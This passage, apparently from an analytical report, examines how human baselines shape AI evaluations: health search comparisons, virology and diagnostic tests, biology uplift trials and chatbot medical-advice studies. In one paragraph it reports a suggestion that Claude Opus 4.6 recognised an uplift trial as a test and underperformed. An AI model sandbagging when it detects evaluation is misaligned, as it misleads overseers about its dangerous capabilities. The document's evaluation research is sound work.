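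The comparison also left open which encyclopaedia to use. Wikipedia had about a third more errors than Britannica, which Britannica's defenders could fairly call a clear loss for Wikipedia. But Wikipedia was free and covered far more subjects, so many readers would have had no article to consult without it.

### Models against search engines on health questions

For most people with a health question, the obvious non-AI alternative is a web search. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) tested both on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain treatment helps a certain disease. Four search engines gave the right answer 50% to 70% of the time. The language models, which are now old, were right about 80% of the time.

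Much of that gap arises because the researchers counted pages that gave no answer as failures. They took the top 20 pages for each question and had GPT-3 read the relevant passage and record "yes", "no" or no answer. Among pages that did answer, 80% to 90% were right, which is as good as the models or better.

The yes-or-no format also favours the models, since anyone can score 50% by guessing. Suppose that 35% of pages give no answer and 85% of the rest are right. The search engine then scores 55%, because pages with no answer count as wrong. Someone who read one page and tossed a coin when it gave no answer would be right about 73% of the time, which would close most of the gap with the models.

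People who find no clear answer on one page click on the next result rather than guess at random, so Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated two kinds of user. The "lazy" user accepts the first page that gives a clear yes or no, and the "diligent" user takes a majority vote of three such pages. The lazy user did about as well as the diligent one or better, and opened about two pages instead of five. The models still generally did better than the simulated users, so the counting rule doesn't explain all of their advantage. But each of the three question sets had only 50 questions, so a score of 80% on one of them has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%.

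The result also depended on how the researchers phrased the request. Prompts that pointed the models towards expert sources usually worked best, but GPT-4 still fell to 68% on one set with one of these prompts. Lay users would rarely write such prompts.

Search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong, which may be the most useful finding for a comparison. Only 4% to 23% of their first ten results had the right answer to these questions, compared with 50% to 60% across all questions. Somebody misled by a model on one of these questions would probably have done no better with a search, so the models' error rate overstates the harm they do relative to searching.

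In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and compared its AI Overviews with the first five ordinary results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results. Compared with those results, the Overviews' sources included more commercial sites such as WebMD and fewer hospitals and government agencies, and they scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility.

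Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against the doctors' schemes, and the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one. The Overviews did much better on emergencies, advising suitably urgent care 94.9% of the time.

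Those grades have no search baseline, because nobody graded the five ordinary results. The comparison covers only the quality of the sources, which was almost unrelated to whether the Overviews were right. Overviews with more credible sources scored slightly higher for accuracy when credibility was measured on one scale, and slightly lower when it was measured on the other. Overviews that cited nothing scored about the same as the rest. So we can't conclude that Google's ordinary results give better answers just because they come from better websites.

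The 38.2% is also hard to interpret alone because the Overviews lost most of their accuracy points for omissions rather than errors. The doctors wrote their grading schemes for somewhat longer chatbot answers. A hospital's web page, written for everybody with a given complaint, would presumably leave out a lot too. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to hide or ignore the Overviews until they improve. That advice is sound only if the links underneath would serve people better, which the researchers could have tested by grading the same five pages.

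### Virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test

Some of the most striking claims about AI come from tests with expert baselines. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions, many with images, about what to do when virus experiments go wrong. This knowledge helps with vaccines but could also help someone make a weapon. The researchers wanted questions whose answers are hard to find online.

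The expert baseline came from 36 virologists, who answered questions matched to their specialties. They could use the internet but not language models, and had about 15 to 30 minutes per question. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered.

With 36 people, 94% means 34 of them, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 81% to 99%, so sampling error does not explain o3's lead over this group. The size of the lead is less clear, because a candidate gets credit for a question only by picking out every true statement and no false ones. If each question had five statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist would get the whole question right 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time. At 85% per statement, the figure would be 44%, so a model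 can double the experts' score by being 11 points better on individual statements.

Experts might score higher under a fairer baseline that gave them more than half an hour, a bonus for correct answers, or a colleague to consult, as virologists do at work. Internet access was also much less useful to them because the questions were chosen to be hard to answer with a search engine. A fairer baseline might still leave the average virologist behind o3, but the 94% figure could fall a long way if many experts gained a few points each.

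Newer models have made the question less pressing. In August 2025, four months after o3, xAI reported that its Grok 4 scored 61%, nearly three times the experts' average. The experts' 22.1% has not changed, and it is a pre-AI baseline, whereas a virologist stuck on a failed cell culture today could ask a chatbot.

The biosecurity concern is that models will help novices, who would otherwise use the internet. Virologists need a model least, so they are the wrong comparison. In laboratory trials so far, novices have benefited much less from models than these test scores might suggest.

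### Doctors in Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft's researchers chose a baseline that made the task harder for the humans. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The participant starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the participant asks for, and each visit and test adds to the total cost.

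Twenty-one generalist doctors from the US and the UK attempted 56 of the most recent cases. They had a median of 12 years' experience and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They reached the right diagnosis 20% of the time, at an average cost of about $3,000 in tests and visits. Microsoft's system, which has a model simulate a panel of five doctors with different roles, was right about 80% of the time when built on o3, at an average cost of about $2,400. Its most accurate setting reached 85.5% but cost about $7,200.

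The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. They had some reason to, because the cases are in print and a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors normally look things up when a patient's case baffles them.

An earlier study gives a rough idea of how much the ban lowered the doctors' scores. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors cases from the same journal series, with all the findings laid out. Unaided, the doctors had the right diagnosis among their ten best guesses in about a third of cases. With search engines and standard medical references, this rose to 44%. A similar improvement in Microsoft's study would lift the doctors from 20% to perhaps 30%. That would narrow the gap to the AI by about a sixth,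 so the ban can't be the main explanation for the gap.

The choice of doctors probably matters more. A family doctor would send these cases to a specialist, and Microsoft compared the AI's panel of five with doctors working alone. A panel of human specialists with references and a few hours might do far better than 30%, though nobody has measured this on the same test. But few patients can get such a panel. For someone who can realistically see only one generalist, Microsoft's baseline is fairer than it looks, except that the doctors had no references.

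All 304 cases involved something unusual enough to publish, and more doctors or better references would not fix that selection problem. Most patients in a real clinic have nothing so unusual, and the right decision is often to order no tests. A system could do very well on these cases and still send healthy people for scans, and the study would not have shown this.

### A checklist for human baselines

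Both expert studies say who their experts were and what they could use, but many studies don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 published benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit. Time limits matter because a model that beats people given ten seconds per image might not beat people given ten minutes.

Kevin Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and wrote a checklist, published as *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. It follows a baseline through five stages:

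| Stage | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Design | Did people and models answer the same questions, and did anyone try the questions out first? |
| Recruitment | Which population do the participants stand for, how did researchers find them, and are there enough of them? |
| Execution | Did people get comparable instructions, tools, time and reasons to try hard? |
| Analysis | Did researchers score people and models the same way, and report the uncertainty for both? |
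| Documentation | Can others see the materials and data, and repeat the comparison? |

The baselines above have different faults when judged by the checklist. The SimpleQA baseline fails on recruitment because it uses only one AI trainer's answers. Microsoft's study falls short on execution because its doctors had no reference materials. The virology test was better executed, but it had only 36 people to represent a whole profession.

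It is hard to test people and models under comparable conditions. People get hungry and bored during a long test and models don't, so identical conditions can be unfair to people. Giving people breaks, pay and a practice round makes the conditions less alike but the comparison more informative, provided the researchers want to know how well people can perform at their best. If they want to know how doctors perform when tired at the end of a shift, they should test them then.

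Expert baselines also cost money, and some can't be done safely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, allows for this. Developers who use a human baseline should report the number of participants, how they recruited them and the testing conditions. If they don't use one, they should explain why it would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer and justify another reference point, such as experts' judgements or the scores of earlier models. This seems a reasonable compromise, although forecasting how well experts would do is a poor substitute for testing them.

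### Comparing two systems without correct answers

All these tests need an answer key, which an organisation replacing one of its own processes often lacks. For such cases, Chen and colleagues propose in *MARIA* to look only for differences between the old process and the AI, without measuring the absolute risk of either. They suggest three kinds of comparison, which they call predictability, capability and interaction dominance.

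A council might want an AI to take over ranking housing applications, where nobody will ever know the correct ranking. To compare predictability, the council could submit the same applications twice, a month apart, and see whether the staff or the AI changes its decisions more often. To compare capability, it could plant contradictions in some applications and count how many each side finds. To compare interaction dominance, it could let each side see and challenge the other's decisions, and record which side has to concede more often.

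Suppose the old process and the AI each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and disagree on 80. Their error rates can't differ by more than 8 percentage points, because they make the same mistakes on the other 920. In each of the 80 disagreements, exactly one of them is right. If a panel of experts studies those cases and sides with the AI in 50 and the staff in 30, the AI's error rate is 2 points lower. The council has then measured the marginal risk with only 80 expert judgements, but it still doesn't know either side's overall error rate, and the AI's could be 3% or 30%.

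That ignorance is the main limit of the approach. If the AI learned from the council's past decisions, it may have picked up the same prejudices, and any applicants both sides wrongly reject will be among the 920 cases that nobody checks. Predictability has a similar flaw, since a process that rejects everyone is perfectly consistent. The third comparison can reward whichever side argues more fluently, which will usually be the language model rather than an overworked housing officer. The council would benefit from also sending its experts a random sample of the 920, even a small one.

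## Trials of AI help in biology against the internet alone

Someone with little training who wanted to make a biological weapon could already use the internet, so trials of how much AI would help usually have an internet-only control group.

Almost any AI would look dangerous in a trial whose control group had no help. A novice with a chatbot would do better than a novice with no resources, even if the chatbot only repeated what is already public in textbooks, scientific papers and teaching videos. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that control groups should have web search and other common tools, so that a trial measures what the AI adds to them. They criticize companies' red-team reports, which describe attempts to get dangerous answers out of a model, for rarely including such a comparison.

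### Planning studies and a small pilot

The first trials asked people to write plans, which is much easier to study than laboratory work. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reported on 15 teams that had planned imaginary biological attacks. RAND had randomly given some teams the internet alone and others a language model as well. The AI made no significant difference to how workable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI really had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.)

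OpenAI's study from the same year, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to a research version of GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. This study and RAND's are both out of date, since RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023 and GPT-4 from the same year.

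A novice also has to be able to carry out a plan in the laboratory. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory biology. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

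Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had finished, and either two or three without it (the paper gives both figures). Staff helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

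Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the trials will be too small. They would rather record exactly where people get stuck. This approach revealed problems in early sessions, when volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that could take in video repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. But a government can't use close observation of ten people to estimate how often AI makes the difference between failure and success.

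### The Active Site trial

The eight-week virus trial that METR described was much larger, with 153 novices. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus they tried to produce does not cause disease.

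Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the control group and 77 to the group with AI. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using language models. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool for the control group, including Google's AI Overviews, and only four of its members later admitted to using AI occasionally. The other group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety filters switched off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

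Neither group could post questions on forums or email anyone for advice. A real novice could do both, and a chatbot partly replaces that kind of help. If anything, the ban should have made the AI look more useful than it would be outside the trial.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two tasks were a warm-up and an extension.

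| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters had expected the AI group to do better, with 27% finishing compared with 12% of the control group. The researchers had planned the trial around even higher figures, 40.4% for the AI group and 18.8% for the control group.

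The strongest evidence of a benefit came from cell culture, but it is suggestive at best. The risk ratio was 1.25 (p = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Excluding people who dropped out can also undo the randomisation if having AI affects who stays.

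People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because the comparisons largely repeat one another: anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that interval. The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the same model gave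 a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also used data from tasks where more people succeeded. Using those data makes sense if AI helps about equally with different tasks, but the molecular cloning result gives some reason to doubt that.

### What the null result rules out

Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the main risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. So few people finished that the trial can't show whether AI helped participants slightly, made no difference or hindered them. The confidence interval rules out a tripling of the completion rate but not a doubling.

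The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, which rules out the 15-point increase the forecasters had expected. But their predicted rates, 27% with AI and 12% without, also give a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval for the risk ratio. The trial can rule out the predicted difference but not the predicted ratio because the forecasters badly overestimated how many people would finish without AI.

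Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which suggests a true completion rate between about 2% and 13%. So even if AI doubled the rate compared with the internet alone, most novices using mid-2025 models would still have failed under these conditions.

How many people would a trial need to detect a doubling? Researchers plan for this using power, the chance that a trial gives a significant result when there really is an effect of a given size. If p₁ is the success rate in the control group and p₂ the rate with AI, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

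n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test, at the 5% level, of whether AI helps, and the 0.842 to 80% power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 250 per group, or 500 people in all, more than three times as many as the 153 in Active Site's trial. Those 153 would have been enough if completion rates had been as high as the researchers expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed one.

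Whether a trial is too small depends on how much uplift would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power for this kind of trial, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. Detecting a doubling with that power would take about 440 people per group. But the smallest effect they give as an example of a safety concern is a fivefold increase, which would take only about 45 per group. The Active Site trial was large enough by that standard, and it ruled out a fivefold increase.

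The completion rates don't measure how likely a novice is to make a virus outside a trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants attempt each task separately. In a real project, a novice would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials and join the steps together.

Participants may not have used the AI well, either. In the AI group, 40% never sent a model a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have helped diagnose problems. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. Over the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

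### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Molecular cloning seemed to support this. Participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, and then do the lab work by hand. By the trial's original count, 56 of the 77 people with AI asked for the correct materials, but only 12 succeeded at the cloning. It looked as if the AI had helped them plan but most had failed at the lab work.

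In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, challenged this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the chat logs and laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had asked for both correct and incorrect pieces of DNA, then used the incorrect ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

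This was partly because the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written requests. They therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as asking for materials. If better advice had given them all a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been roughly 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, against 18% of the control group. The 32% is probably too high, because people who planned correctly despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. The 41% also comes only from people with AI. Some of the control group presumably planned badly too, and their results would need the same adjustment before anyone could say how much of the missing uplift came from bad advice.

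In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak warned in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this warning some support. Hong and colleagues note that people often assume cell culture requires a teacher, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Far fewer managed the other two core tasks, so inexperience was still an obstacle for most people.

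A new trial would settle more than a reanalysis can. The first one cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of the leading biology benchmarks. Skilled staff and time were scarcer than money. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests done at each model's release can be trusted. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size using the models of late 2026.

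### How one test gives four headlines

Models of the same generation looked far more useful to novices on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group had the internet without AI. The other group could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

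In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI had an accuracy of a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for controls. This is a large effect, with accuracy roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 20% means odds of 0.25.

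Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts, who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, yet they usually did worse than the models did alone. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 41.3%, and each baseline suggests a different story:

| Baseline | Baseline score | A possible headline for the 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 100% | Novices with AI get most questions wrong |
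| Novices with the internet | 10.4% | AI quadruples novices' scores |
| Experts with the internet | 31.0% | Novices with AI beat the experts |
| Models alone, on average | 41.1% | Novices add nothing to the AI |

All four are accurate. The second measures uplift. The third would matter to someone who could otherwise recruit an expert, and it shows how far AI can make up for missing training. The fourth suggests that most of the performance came from the models.

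The pattern varies between tests. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5% and the best model's 49.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, some of those questions were online in full, and a few participants found them. The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair because the experts had little time per question, as in the Virology Capabilities Test.

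The design was weaker than Active Site's. The results on the short questions came from ten people in subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on the long tasks, usually one each. Ten people is a small sample even if they answer many questions, because others might use AI better or worse.

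In one long task, both groups received a published paper that was central to the problem. The AI group lost its usual advantage, scoring 53.4% against the control group's 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the AI's usual benefit comes from finding the right source, which both groups already had here. That seems plausible, but the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. If they are right, the measured uplift would be smaller against a control group that already knows the literature.

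About 90% of the novices with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This suggests that mid-2025 safeguards did little to reduce uplift on these tasks, although many of the questions were about ordinary biology and a model should answer them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift from written tests with uplift from laboratory work, and recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. The two trials are hard to compare directly because Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas Active Site's participants had to make a long series of decisions and movements correctly, and one piece of bad advice could waste days. A model can therefore greatly improve the average written answer while most people still can't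 finish the laboratory work.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior researcher at a US Army laboratory probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People like these may need help with only one or two steps. They know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model could help them do harm long before it can guide a novice through a whole project.

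The obvious reply is that there are far more novices. What matters for society is the sum over all groups:

added risk = Σ (number of people who would try × increase in their chance of success)

If 1,000 novices tried and AI raised each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 0.1 expected successes. Raising two experts' chances by 5 percentage points each would add the same amount. Since nobody has good figures for either group, the claim that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift is a guess. The claim that expert uplift comes earlier is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how many experts there are, so a trial with experts could serve as an early warning.

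Whether experts gain first is less clear. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but neither result was reliable. Novices gained a great deal on Zhang and colleagues' tests, partly because they started from almost nothing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a small improvement could do more damage in their hands.

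Most evidence on experts comes from AI companies. Anthropic has had PhD biologists write laboratory plans with and without its models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without, and experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's threshold of 2. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. A trial that small can't distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2, and probably can't distinguish it from 1.5.

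The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the model may have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed. Trials with human participants measure uplift only if the model behaves as it would for real users.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, gave average scores of 0.64 for experts with AI and 0.37 for experts with only the internet. The difference was significant, though even the best plan was not fully workable. The ratio of those scores is 1.73, lower than the 1.97 for the older Opus 4.5. The two ratios are comparable only if the tasks were equally hard and the control groups equally strong, so the lower ratio doesn't show that Mythos Preview is less useful to experts.

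Ratios have a further problem on a scale that stops at 1. If the control group scores 0.37, the ratio can't exceed 2.7 even with a perfect AI. If the control group scores more than 0.5, no AI can double its score, so a threshold of 2 would never be crossed however dangerous the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the same ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift. When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new and alarming capability. But a single success can make the ratio infinite by chance. If only one person succeeded in a trial of 77 people with AI and 76 without, that person would be in the AI group about half the time even if the AI were useless.

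All these expert trials ended with a written plan, and no published trial appears to have compared experts' laboratory work with and without AI. METR expects such trials to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the work is new. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so two small groups may not match even after randomisation. Researchers could address this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without, in random order, and comparing that expert's two results.

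### No effect or no danger

Most of these trials test whether uplift differs from zero. That alone is not enough to judge safety, because a very large trial can detect an effect too small to matter and a small trial can miss a dangerous one. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, proposed a rule that also depends on the size of the effect.

They applied it to an Amazon model before its release. In the trial, 527 people with limited training in a relevant science (possibly none, for the nuclear scenario) wrote plans for imaginary attacks. One group planned with the internet alone, another planned with AI from the start, and a third planned with the internet and revised its plans with AI the next day. The third group shows whether AI is better at starting a plan or at improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

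Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" if, on at least one score, it is statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the length of the scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. There was no material uplift in biology. Only the plans for radiological attacks showed material uplift, and it no longer appeared when the test was repeated after Amazon added safeguards.

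The biology results also show that absolute and relative measures can lead to different conclusions. The experts rated the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as good as an expert's or better. This exceeded a separate 10% warning threshold, which involved no comparison with a baseline. But by Gupta and colleagues' rule, the same AI gave people no material advantage over a search engine.

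Under the rule, an AI fails only if its effect is both statistically distinguishable from zero and above a minimum size. An AI can therefore pass because its effect is small or because the trial is too small to detect it. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a missed effect more likely. In biology, 49 people used AI from the start and 90 did not. If AI improved plans by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, comparing those groups would detect it about 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 40% of the time after correcting for 20 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and favor reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

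The 10% minimum also suits some scores better than others. One panel of experts put the average chance of mass casualties from the AI-assisted biology plans at only 2.6%. If AI had doubled that chance from 1.3%, the increase would have been far below the 10 points needed to count as material, although such a doubling is surely worth knowing about.

A safer rule would require evidence that a model is harmless. Researchers would choose the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a version of this, called equivalence testing, for any result that isn't statistically significant. Researchers could then conclude that the uplift is below the threshold, above it, or still unknown.

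The upper limit in the Active Site trial was about 7 extra completions per 100 novices. By this rule, the models of mid-2025 were below the threshold if 10 extra completions would be dangerous, but the result is inconclusive if 5 would be. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the data, since otherwise they may choose one that the result satisfies. They can't derive it from statistics, because it depends on how much harm each extra success could do.

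## Trials of AI in medical decisions

Finding no uplift is good news in a biology trial but disappointing in medicine, where people use AI in the hope of making better decisions.

### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each read one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

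The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. This is close to the baseline Tappin asks for, which is what the same people would otherwise have done. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

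| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | just under half | about 43% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. The control group and the users of each model did not differ significantly in their choice of action. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on those comparisons is about 6 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

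How well the models did depends on the baseline. By the standard of a medical exam, they did very well. They named a relevant condition 95% of the time and usually beat the 60% pass mark on related questions from licensing exams. But people who used the models were no better at choosing what to do than people who used their usual methods, and they were worse at naming the condition.

Most of the coverage reported the result for choice of action, as in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). On their group's website, Bean and colleagues went further, writing that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment. The paper's abstract understates one result by describing people with chatbots as "no better than the control group" on both measures, although they were significantly worse at naming conditions.

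For most patients, choosing what to do matters more than naming the condition. Someone who goes to hospital with bleeding in the brain will get a diagnosis there, whether or not they guessed it at home. So "no better than usual" seems the fairest summary.

Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". This is right as a statement about absolute risk, since people using a chatbot chose the wrong action more than half the time. But the control group also chose wrongly more than half the time, and the trial provides no evidence that a search engine is safer for this decision.

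### Between the model and the user

A relevant condition appeared in 95% of answers when the models worked alone, about 69% of their conversations with participants, and at most 34.5% of the participants' final answers. Information was therefore lost both when participants described the case to the model and when they used its replies to form their answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message described only part of the problem. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. In a clinic, filling this gap is the doctor's job, because a person with no medical training doesn't know which details a doctor would ask about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper, calls it the "preformulation gap" and cites a classic study of outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were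 enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new cases.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described very similar symptoms of a brain bleed, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot told somebody in Britain to call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants could barely tell the chatbots' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, compared with about 34% if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

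The fall from 95% to 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list was more likely to be marked correct. A model asked to name every relevant condition will usually list more than 1.33 of them. The gap was much smaller when participants and models had to choose a single action, at about 12 percentage points or a little more.

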